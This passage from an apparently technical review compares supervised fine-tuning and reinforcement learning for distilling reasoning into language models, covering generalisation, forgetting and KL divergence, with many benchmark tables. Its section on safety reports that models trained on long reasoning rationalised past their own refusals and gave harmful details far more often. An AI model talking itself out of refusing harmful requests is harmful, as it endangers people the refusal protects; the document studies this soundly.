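| Face cards worth 5 | 23 | 71 | 90 | 93 | 80 |
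| Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | 6 | 7 | 86 | 89 | 80 |
| Five cards instead of four | 0 | 1 | 26 | 29 | 22 |

Varying the training prompts alone raised Qwen's score from zero to at least 84 per cent on every set of renamed moves, and its score in the fake environment fell to zero. The loss function didn't change, so SFT doesn't inevitably teach a model to ignore its instructions.

On the exact rule Chu and colleagues tested, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts raised Qwen's score only from 6 to 7 per cent. For that rule, the researchers' own figures don't support their conclusion that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. The model probably struggled with the arithmetic, because no card in training was worth more than 10. The same model scored only 3 per cent on hands that contained a number from 14 to 19, although those hands required no new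 rule. The original test therefore combined an unfamiliar rule with unfamiliar numbers, and varied prompts help only with the rule. Chain-of-thought answers, which let the model work through the sums, raised the score to 86 per cent.

Chain of thought also helped with some harder problems, but not all. On the larger Sokoban grid with one box, Qwen scored 53 per cent after training on reasoning, compared with 64 per cent after training on bare answers. Only the two remedies combined beat bare answers on every test.

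The combination also beat RL in 27 of 28 comparisons across the two models and two tasks. The exception was five-card hands with Llama, where RL led by 37 to 23 per cent. But the RL baseline was weak. After RL, Llama solved only 43 per cent of the puzzles it had trained on, compared with 92 per cent after SFT on bare answers. This may be partly because the Sokoban reward gave full credit only for the move the search program had chosen, though a position often has more than one good move. The researchers also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which somewhat inflates all the reported scores.

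A more basic problem with treating this as a win for SFT over RL is that the chain-of-thought answers came from Qwen3-8B after the researchers had trained it with RL on each task. They sampled 16 answers to every question and discarded the wrong ones. They then used SFT to train another model on the remaining answers, which RL had helped produce. The result is good news for distillation, whose purpose is to pass on what a teacher has learned, but it doesn't show that a developer could have done without RL.

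### A fall and a recovery

Developers who distil reasoning models mostly want broader skills than a puzzle requires. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, an ICML 2026 paper led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, studies a case closer to that use. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought from Qwen3-32B, keeping only answers that a checking program had confirmed. They trained for eight passes over the data, or 640 updates, and tested the model along the way. The table shows percentages averaged over three training runs.

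| Benchmark | Base model | 20 updates | 80 updates (one pass) | 640 updates (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (school competition maths) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 14.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 61.8 | 40.8 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
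| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

After 20 updates, the model had lost more than half of its programming score and nearly half of its instruction-following score. By the end, it was better than the base model at everything in the table, although it had trained only on mathematics. Stopping after one pass would have shown large gains in mathematics, small gains in science and programming, and a loss in instruction following, which is roughly the usual complaint about SFT.

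The length of the responses helps to explain the fall. The base model's answers to the science questions averaged about 1,000 tokens. After 20 updates they averaged 23,300, and by the end 9,000. On IFEval they averaged 28,300 tokens at the low point, with a limit of 32,768, so many must have hit the limit before reaching an answer. At that stage the model had learned to produce long reasoning without learning to finish it. In one geometry problem, the model after 40 updates reached an equation it couldn't solve, noted several times that it was stuck, and continued until it hit the limit. The fully trained model made an arithmetic error on the same problem, but found and corrected it by checking the result with a second method.

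*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found much the same pattern when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning. Training on programming problems instead of mathematics also caused an early fall and a later recovery, with a higher final score in programming (66.9) and a lower one on AIME (60.3). IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base fell on MATH500 from 74.5 to 20.1 and then rose to 92.9. But its instruction-following score started at 55.2 and finished at 42.3, so longer training did not restore everything that SFT had damaged.

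### Repetition and overfitting

Repeated training on the same answers, which might seem likely to cause memorisation, improved results in a comparison of two runs with the same number of updates and the same batch size. One model saw 2,560 examples eight times each, and the other saw 20,480 examples once. The model with fewer examples did better on AIME (61.7 per cent against 48.0), on GPQA (59.9 against 46.8) and in programming (51.7 against 45.4), and was slightly behind on only one of the nine benchmarks. More variety still helped. The main run, which made eight passes over all 20,480 examples in larger batches, beat both on most tests, though it also processed eight times as many examples in total.

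They then tried to make the model overfit. Sixteen passes with a gradually declining learning rate did no harm, and the AIME score ended at 68.7. Keeping the rate constant led to some late losses outside mathematics. Clear damage appeared only when they also doubled the rate. In that run, the programming score rose to 51.3 and then fell to 30.9, and AIME dropped from 56.7 to 37.0. If the model had simply become too specialised in mathematics, its AIME score should not have fallen.

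This seems to contradict the Sokoban result, where more SFT made the models worse on renamed moves. The difference probably lies in what the models could still learn from further training. With a fixed prompt and one-word answers, the Sokoban models could fit the data with a shortcut, which longer training only reinforced. The long solutions are much harder to imitate, and models learn their rambling style first. Longer training gives a model time to get past the style and learn the method. Whether longer training helps therefore depends on the dataset.

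### Which answers the model learns from

Next, the researchers held the training schedule fixed and changed the answers. One dataset kept the 20,480 problems but removed the chain of thought, leaving only the teacher's final worked solution. Another paired the same problems with solutions written by people, which were short and often skipped steps. A third replaced the problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. These are the final scores for the 14-billion-parameter model, from a single run each:

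| Benchmark | Base model | Long reasoning | Reasoning removed | Human solutions | Countdown, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 74.8 | 91.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 20.4 | 43.8 |
| GPQA | 41.8 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 38.4 | 53.0 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 61.3 |

Training on the human solutions made the model worse at every test in the table, including mathematics. The model recovered with longer training on the teacher's reasoning, but not on the human solutions. Several earlier studies of SFT used only the human-solution dataset, and a researcher who did the same here would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.

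The Countdown column is the most surprising, because the game is almost the same as the one in which Chu and colleagues saw SFT fail, yet here training on it nearly tripled the AIME score and improved programming and science scores. Countdown contains almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model must have learned something more general from the reasoning, such as trying a combination, checking it and going back if it fails. But the base model has to be able to use these methods. InternLM2.5-20B-Base, which is larger but started out weaker at mathematics, gained less than a point on MATH500 from Countdown.

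The model trained without long reasoning followed instructions slightly better than the one trained with it, and wrote better replies to everyday requests, according to an automatic judge.

The final solutions in the "reasoning removed" set were better than the human-written ones, but they were probably also closer to what the student would have written itself, because they came from Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family. This experiment can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of familiarity.

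### Four sizes of student

The same data and schedule had very different effects on models of different sizes. Each cell gives the score before and after SFT on the long mathematics solutions.

| Student | MATH500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 58.9 → 56.2 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 35.0 → 33.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 70.8 → 86.2 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 49.2 → 47.7 |
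| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.8 → 90.1 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 77.8 → 95.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 64.2 → 68.9 |

The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got worse on all four tests, and only the largest improved much at programming. The smallest never left the rambling stage, and after all 640 updates its AIME answers still averaged 29,900 tokens, close to the limit. On one number-theory problem it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it would check them. The largest student's advantage over the smallest in predicting the teacher's text was greatest at words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where the reasoning changes direction. This comparison used only 11 solutions, so it is suggestive at best.

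The small model could still learn from this teacher. After training on the same solutions with the reasoning removed, its GPQA score rose from 14.3 to 27.1 and its IFEval score from 35.0 to 40.6. But it couldn't make use of very long answers, at least with this amount of training.

### A loss of safety

The models became worse at refusing harmful requests as their other abilities improved. The researchers gave them 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. The 14-billion-parameter base model fully complied with 20.0 per cent of the requests. This rose to 53.7 per cent after SFT on the long mathematics solutions, but only to 23.3 per cent after SFT on the same solutions without the reasoning. The problems and final answers were identical, so the long reasoning must have caused most of the increase.

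The base model often refused in one sentence. After SFT, it typically began with a warning, decided in its reasoning that the request might have an educational purpose, and then gave the harmful details with some caveats. The researchers suggest that it had learned to persist through obstacles and came to treat its own refusal as one. They found such rationalising in 67.3 per cent of the long-reasoning model's replies and 6.3 per cent of the base model's, and it rose and fell almost exactly with compliance during training. But they measured it by counting phrases from a list, and a model that writes more will use more of them, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two datasets.

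### Two similar experiments with opposite results

The maths-only experiment by Huan and colleagues used the same base model, teacher and learning rate as the Shanghai team's, but its student got worse at programming and at all four non-reasoning tests. The most obvious difference is the length of training. Huan and colleagues made 1.5 passes over 47,000 problems, or about 138 updates, to match their 140-step RL run. The table compares their student with the Shanghai team's after a similar number of updates.

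| Benchmark | Base model, 2025 tests | SFT, about 138 updates | Base model, 2026 tests | SFT, 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 14.7 | 55.3 |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 51.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 37.5 | 48.2 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 64.2 | 61.7 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 54.7 | 73.1 |

Short training does not fully explain the gap between the two students. At this point they score similarly in competition mathematics and science, but far apart in programming, instruction following and HaluEval. The Shanghai team's model did score very low on programming and instruction following, but only in the first few dozen updates, when it was also much weaker at mathematics. Its HaluEval score never fell below about 50 per cent.

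HaluEval offers the best clue to the rest of the gap. The model is given a statement and has to judge whether it contains false information. EvalScope's *HaluEval* page gives the expected output as yes or no, so guessing would get about half of the answers right on a balanced set. To answer yes or no and be wrong 97.7 per cent of the time, a model would have to work out nearly all the right answers and give the opposite. It is far more likely that the scoring program marked replies wrong because it couldn't find a "yes" or "no" in the expected place.

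Other scores from Huan and colleagues support this reading. Llama-3.1-8B got 2.9 per cent on HaluEval without any fine-tuning and 1.8 per cent after RL, so neither SFT nor forgetting can be the general cause of such low scores. Among SFT models, OpenThinker2-7B got 0.1 per cent and LIMO-32B got 71.2. The finished Qwen3-14B's HaluEval score recovers when a user switches thinking off, and its IFEval score also rises, from 42.9 to 90.5. Many IFEval prompts restrict the form of the whole response, so reasoning that begins "Okay, so I need to" may break the restriction if the scorer counts it as part of the reply.

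Both teams ran HaluEval with the *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, an open-source testing program. Its developers added an option to remove reasoning before scoring in July 2025, the same month Huan and colleagues released their paper. The appendix to that paper doesn't mention removing reasoning. The Shanghai team removed it before scoring IFEval and several other tests, but its appendix doesn't list this step for HaluEval, so it is uncertain whether the team did the same there. The base model scored 35.7 per cent in one paper and 54.7 in the other, so the two setups differed before any training.

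The idea that the answers were unreadable is therefore inferred from the scores. Neither paper confirms it, and it probably doesn't explain everything. The student that Huan and colleagues trained without long reasoning did almost as badly on HaluEval, though it may have written a worked solution where the test required one word. The thinking student's large drop on MC-TACO, a multiple-choice test, is harder to explain by formatting.

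A model that writes pages of deliberation around a one-word answer is still a worse product, but this fault is different from lost knowledge. A developer may be able to correct it with a modest number of short examples or a better prompt. An evaluation that counts both faults as "forgetting" will overstate how much SFT has destroyed.

### RL under the same conditions

The data view explains why SFT fails in particular experiments, but it doesn't explain as well why RL so often does better in the same ones. In Chu and colleagues' card game, RL trained on the same unchanging rule as SFT. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, it trained on the same problems with about as many updates. RL avoided SFT's losses both times, so something other than these shared conditions must have protected it.

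The Shanghai team compared SFT with RL by training Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same problems. They kept the batch size and number of updates the same as in the main SFT run and tried two versions of the reward. SFT won all five tests of mathematics and other reasoning, including AIME by 66.0 to 19.7 and programming by 55.1 to 44.0, while results on general abilities were mixed. The team cautions that this doesn't make SFT the better method, because the two runs didn't use equal computation and GRPO is sensitive to reward design. The RL run by Huan and colleagues reached 55.7 on AIME from the same base model, so the Shanghai team's GRPO run fell far short of what RL can do there. The SFT model also had a much larger model to learn from, while the GRPO model received only a reward for correct answers and formatting. Neither this paper nor the one on Sokoban gave SFT as many sampled answers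 as RL uses in its rollouts.

A smaller experiment in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* hints that staying close to the original model may protect RL from this failure. The researchers kept the fixed prompts and bare answers but added a penalty for moving away from the original model. With the strongest penalty on changes in its output probabilities, Llama's success on Sokoban with moves named by random symbols rose from 0 to 77 per cent. (Only the Llama results are usable here, because two of the Qwen rows repeat them exactly.) The penalty also held back learning, and success fell from 92 to 78 per cent on ordinary puzzles and from 71 to 10 per cent in the card game. Varied prompts were a much better remedy, but the penalty restored much of the model's ability to follow new instructions even though the training data was just as narrow as before.

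## The case that what matters is whose outputs the model trains on

RL may not need an explicit penalty to keep a model near its starting point, because it trains on answers the model has just generated, which already have fairly high probability under the model. This is on-policy training. SFT on answers from people or another model is off-policy, and those answers can be very different from anything the model being trained would have generated. Several research groups now think this difference in where the answers come from explains most of the gap between SFT and RL. Their evidence comes mainly from studies of forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning.

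### Equal gains, unequal losses

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (writing the right API calls). They also trained OpenVLA-7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can. RL used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. SFT used the same prompts, with correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They tested the language models for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

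A higher learning rate often brings both more learning and more forgetting, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run would be of little use. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. Under RL, performance on the old tasks stayed nearly flat as accuracy on the new task rose. Under SFT it fell, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops. In chemistry and tool use, performance on the old tasks dropped only slightly at first, then much more as accuracy on the new task rose further. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters faced the same trade-off in chemistry, so using a larger student didn't prevent the forgetting.

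To check that answer format alone didn't explain the low scores, Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change from the base model, the RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. SFT had changed much more than the format of the answers, although a large internal change doesn't necessarily mean the model lost an ability.

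The problem may be smaller than the mathematics curve implies. R1 wrote the reasoning for those examples, the student had only 3 billion parameters, and SFT lasted one or two passes over the data. The Shanghai team's experiments suggest that small students struggle with long reasoning and even a large one can need several passes to recover from an early drop in performance.

### Distance from the base model

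Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the base model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\right]$$

The main test used a small network that had learned to label both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Fine-tuning taught it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the answer for a picture of a 4 could be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. RL rewarded every correct answer equally, while SFT imposed an arbitrary choice, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. The drop in the network's accuracy on clothing measured how much it had forgotten.

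Across hundreds of runs, SFT and RL fell on the same curve, and KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Measures of change in the network's weights explained 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

A small example shows why on-policy training tends to keep this distance short. Suppose that a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. It gives the remaining 0.5 to a wrong answer. Two fine-tuned models can both reach perfect accuracy:

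| | Base model | Correct answers kept in proportion | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Probability of B (correct) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| KL from the tuned to the base model | 0 | ln 2 = 0.69 | ln 10 = 2.30 |

The first tuned model doubles the probability of each correct answer, so its divergence is $0.8\ln 2 + 0.2\ln 2 = \ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no perfectly accurate model can have a smaller divergence. Rejection sampling from the base model produces exactly these proportions, and each policy-gradient step with a right-or-wrong reward moves towards the same kind of target. Under idealised conditions that real neural networks generally don't meet, RL ends at the perfectly accurate model nearest to its starting point.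 Where SFT ends depends on the teacher's answers. If the teacher always writes B, the student ends 2.30 nats from the base model, and if the teacher always writes A, it ends 0.92 nats away.

The forgetting law uses KL in the other direction, from the base to the tuned model. This KL is infinite for both tuned models, because they give zero probability to an answer the base model gives half the time. If each model instead kept a probability of 0.01 for every answer it had dropped, the values would be 1.61 and 3.20, so the order is the same.

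Two further results from the digit task matter most for distillation. In the first, the researchers used SFT to train the network on the correct labels that would change it least, and this gave a better trade-off between new-task and old-task performance than RL. In the second, they used SFT to train a network on the outputs of an RL-trained one, and it matched the RL network on both tasks. If this holds for language models, the SFT loss doesn't cause forgetting, and a student can copy an RL-trained teacher without the forgetting usually seen with SFT.

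However, the teacher and student started from the same network, so the teacher's answers were probably close to what the student would have produced. A student that learns from another company's model doesn't have this advantage.

### The model's own answers, or its mistakes?

To find out whether RL forgets less because it trains on the model's own answers or because it pushes wrong ones down, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

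| | Learns only from correct answers | Also pushes wrong answers down |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Off-policy | SFT | SimPO |

With these rewards, REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, amounts to online rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its own correct answers. SimPO compares correct answers with incorrect ones, and here both came from other models. REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. The source of the answers made a large difference to forgetting, and penalising wrong answers made little.

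Chen, Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* (2026), first released in October 2025. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, the arithmetic game. For SFT, they used only the correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each cell in the table gives the change in percentage points on the trained task, followed by the average change on the other tests.

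| Model and training task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
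| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

REINFORCE often learned less than SFT, which might by itself explain why it forgot less. But that can't explain GRPO's results on Countdown, where it learned more than twice as much as SFT and forgot nothing. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction following.

But training on the model's own answers was not enough to prevent losses on other tests. In a variant called Self-SFT, each model wrote up to five answers to every prompt before training began, and SFT then used the correct ones. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on general knowledge this way, it lost 34.6 points on the other tests, more than the 28.9 it lost with the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. This conflicts with the example of A and B, which implies that a model's own correct answers should be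 nearly ideal data.

The likely reason is that a few samples represent the whole distribution poorly. Repeated training on them can make those particular answers far more probable than the model's other possible answers, and a fixed dataset doesn't correct this as the model changes. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass, SFT on those answers matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on the answers that GRPO generated during training also came close to GRPO, which supports the digit result in real language models.

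How often the answers must be resampled seems to depend on the task. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used SFT to shorten models' reasoning. Continual resampling preserved accuracy, but training in seven rounds on fixed sets of answers reduced it substantially.

### A rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute RL's advantage to selective updates. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model for text and images, on seven question-answering tasks in turn. Accuracy on each task ended an average of 10.4 points below its best under SFT and 2.3 points below under GRPO. Removing the KL penalty or the chain of thought barely changed GRPO's final accuracy, although training without the penalty was unstable and needed several restarts.

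According to Lai and colleagues, RL causes less forgetting because GRPO makes no update on questions where every rollout earns the same reward, while SFT keeps training the model towards the reference answer even after it has mastered the question. They describe this explanation as empirically motivated but not formally proven.

Chen and colleagues object that REINFORCE has no such advantage estimate and still forgets little. But the two explanations overlap more than this suggests. If the model answers a question correctly every time, REINFORCE gives all of its answers the same weight, and the average gradient is

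$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=0$$

because raising every answer in proportion to its own probability changes nothing. On-policy training therefore leaves mastered questions alone on average, even without GRPO's advantage. With a fixed reference answer, the pushes don't cancel.

Lai and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for RL, and very different batch sizes, so the training settings may account for part of the gap. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that mild SFT could teach a skill efficiently, while aggressive SFT harmed unrelated skills and sometimes the target task. The sweeps by Shenfeld and colleagues are better evidence here because they compare the best trade-offs across many settings.

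### Where KL fails to predict forgetting

The KL law is less dependable outside the experiments that produced it. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. GRPO had the smallest divergences and the least forgetting, but among the SFT runs a larger divergence often went with less forgetting. The relationship also varied by task. Llama-3.2-1B lost 35 points after training on general knowledge, with a divergence of 39, but lost none after training on Countdown, with a divergence of 71.

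Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law on models that were learning facts from documents. Their eight correlations between KL and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, and three were negative. Each was calculated from only a handful of trained models, so the individual values are unreliable, but together they give the law little support in this setting.

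They also had each model rewrite the documents in its own words before SFT, but this didn't reliably help. Qwen3-8B's score on IFEval fell from 85.5 to 75.5 after training on the original documents, and to 49.9 after training on its own rewrites. The rewrites may have matched the model's style, but they were only weakly on-policy because they still contained facts it would never have stated unprompted.

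RL can forget too. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies used old or narrow benchmarks, which the models may have partly seen in pretraining. They found that standard RL caused substantial forgetting on five recent tasks with text and images, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. In an earlier simulation with simple bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that RL preserved old knowledge except when the new target was very far from the starting point.

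Luo and colleagues locate the problem in where the law measures KL. Forgetting happens on old tasks, so they derive a limit from the divergence there:

$$|\text{change in expected reward on the old task}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}}$$

$B$ is the largest possible difference in reward, $H$ is the maximum answer length, and $\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token from the old model to the new one, on the old model's own answers to the old task. A small divergence on the old task guarantees a small change, while a large one makes forgetting possible but not inevitable. Divergence on the new task is a useful substitute only when the two tasks are similar enough.

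In robot control, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that on-policy RL avoided serious forgetting only when combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

### Training on another model's chat answers

A 2026 study of ways to control misaligned AI bears on what makes another model's answers harmful. Researchers trained several student models on teachers' replies to ordinary chat requests, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four unrelated benchmarks. Scores on instruction following and general knowledge mostly held up, but some students became much worse at mathematics, especially on problems that need a long chain of reasoning.

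Imitation of weaker teachers does not fully explain the damage, because Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than the students. Across all the teacher-student pairs, the fitted trend predicted substantial damage even when teacher and student were equally capable.

The damage correlated only weakly with the text's perplexity under the student, a standard measure that is higher the less probable the text is. The argument about $1/p$ weights would suggest that improbable text causes the damage, but lists of three-digit numbers from a teacher had higher perplexity than its chat replies and did much less harm. This doesn't contradict the KL law, which concerns how far the model moved during training, not how improbable the data was beforehand.

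The researchers favour the explanation that the student adopts a style of reasoning it isn't good at using. For example, Qwen models usually format mathematics in a way that Llama-8B seldom does in chat, and they stopped doing so after training on Llama's replies. The best evidence is that a small amount of SFT on chat replies the student had written before the damage usually restored most of its mathematical performance, even though those replies were unrelated to the tests.

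In another experiment, the researchers trained the student on a mix of its own replies and the teacher's, with a different label in the prompt for each. The student later reasoned badly under the teacher's label but normally under its own, so it had evidently kept its mathematical ability. They also had models write replies as a pirate, then trained them on those replies without the pirate instruction. These replies are technically off-policy, but training on them did little harm apart from lowering instruction-following scores. So the harm may depend less on whether the text is strictly on-policy than on whether it keeps the model's own way of reasoning.

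Some of the loss may be harder to reverse. When a damaged Qwen model was allowed up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, the gap between it and the original narrowed but didn't close. RL restored the lost performance only in some cases.

### Keeping the original model

If SFT hides or damages old abilities, a developer can keep the original model and use both. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) do this without further training. The fine-tuned model answers first. The original model then reads the question and that answer, with instructions to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply.

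They tested 19 pairs of models, specialised in mathematics, programming or estimating the nutritional content of meals. The scores are averages in per cent.

| Test | Parent model | Fine-tuned model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, maths models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage), coding models | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
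| Recognising a message that isn't about food, nutrition models | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

Across all the tests, the combination kept 92.0 per cent of the gains from fine-tuning and closed 94.2 per cent of the gap in general abilities. In one example of the forgetting, a nutrition model assigned a carbohydrate value to the message "Hello, world!", which its parent model treated as unrelated to food.

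However, the method needs two models to answer every question. The fine-tuned model is also no better on its own, so the method doesn't help a developer who wants to distil everything into a single small model.

### Less forgetting and better learning

Some of what Chu and colleagues called a failure to generalise was forgetting, because in text navigation the model could already follow the changed rule before further SFT destroyed that ability. The on-policy view could explain why RL preserved it. If the rule never changes during training, RL gives the model no extra reward for reading it. But if the starting model already reads the rule, a model that still does so is probably closer to the starting model than one that has stopped. RL tends to find a nearby solution, so it would be more likely to produce a model that keeps reading the rule.

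This doesn't explain how RL improved on the starting model in that task, or why it did so much better than SFT at multiplying longer numbers. Staying close to the base model protects what it can already do, but can be a disadvantage in distillation, which is often meant to teach answers that the student would almost never produce. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, GRPO raised accuracy on questions about pathology images from 21.8 to 41.3 per cent, while SFT raised it to 62.2 per cent.

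Some separate evidence suggests that on-policy training also improves learning. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model that learned new facts by on-policy distillation answered 89 per cent of questions correctly under strict marking, compared with 80 per cent after SFT.

The blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* measured learning and forgetting separately, on a task that asks a model to fix a bug without changing anything else. On kinds of bug not seen in training, the SFT and RL models had similar success (77.5 and 79.2 per cent). But the SFT model made far more unnecessary changes, with an average edit score of 0.450 against 0.063 for the RL model, where lower is better. It also scored lower on general programming, at 28.6 per cent against 32.0. A student trained on the SFT model by on-policy distillation did better than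 its teacher on both measures, with an edit score of 0.059 and a programming score of 29.7 per cent. This is a single small experiment, but it suggests that whose outputs a model trains on can affect both what it learns and what it forgets.

A model can still learn skills that transfer from off-policy answers, as the student did in the Shanghai team's main experiment, although its teacher came from the same model family.

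## Whether imitation transfers a teacher's skill or only its manner

If SFT only memorises, a distilled model should have a limit that no amount of training removes. The argument for such a limit goes as follows:

1. Distillation is SFT on a teacher's answers.
2. SFT teaches a student only what its examples cover.
3. No set of examples covers everything the student will meet.
4. So the student falls short of its teacher wherever coverage ends.

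### What the argument needs

The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes distillation, in the everyday use of the word, as training on synthetic data. Equating distillation with SFT is fair in that sense, but not for on-policy distillation.

The argument is convincing only if "cover" has a broad sense in its second step and a narrow sense in its third. The second step, that SFT teaches only what its examples cover, is false if an example covers only questions very like its own, because the Shanghai team's student trained on mathematics alone and got better at programming. The step is close to true if an example covers every question that its method can solve. But then it's no longer obvious that coverage must run out, which is the third step, because there are endlessly many algebra problems and far fewer ways of solving them.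 Facts are different, since a thousand answers about history don't reveal the date of a battle that none of them mentions.

The conclusion also assumes that the teacher does well on cases the training examples don't cover and that the student, despite its own pretraining, doesn't. Even then, the gap between them is a lasting limit only if the developer can't add examples that cover those cases.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Let $c$ be the share of cases that the training data covers, $a$ the student's score on those cases, and $b$ its score on the rest. Its overall score is

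$$S = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

Suppose the student scores 0.88 on covered cases and 0.30 elsewhere.

| Change | Coverage | Covered cases | Other cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| More coverage | 90% | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Better teacher | 60% | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Better generalisation | 60% | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

A better teacher adds only 0.03, because the student improves only on cases the data covers. If the first teacher scores 0.90 everywhere, the student starts 0.25 behind it, and nearly all of that gap comes from the uncovered cases. So the argument for a ceiling depends mostly on the student's score of 0.30 on those cases. That score rises if imitation transfers some of the teacher's skill, but stays where pretraining left it or falls if imitation transfers only the teacher's manner.

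### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that imitation transfers only a teacher's manner. At the time, several groups had fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on ChatGPT's replies and reported near parity with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of such data, mostly conversations users had posted online.

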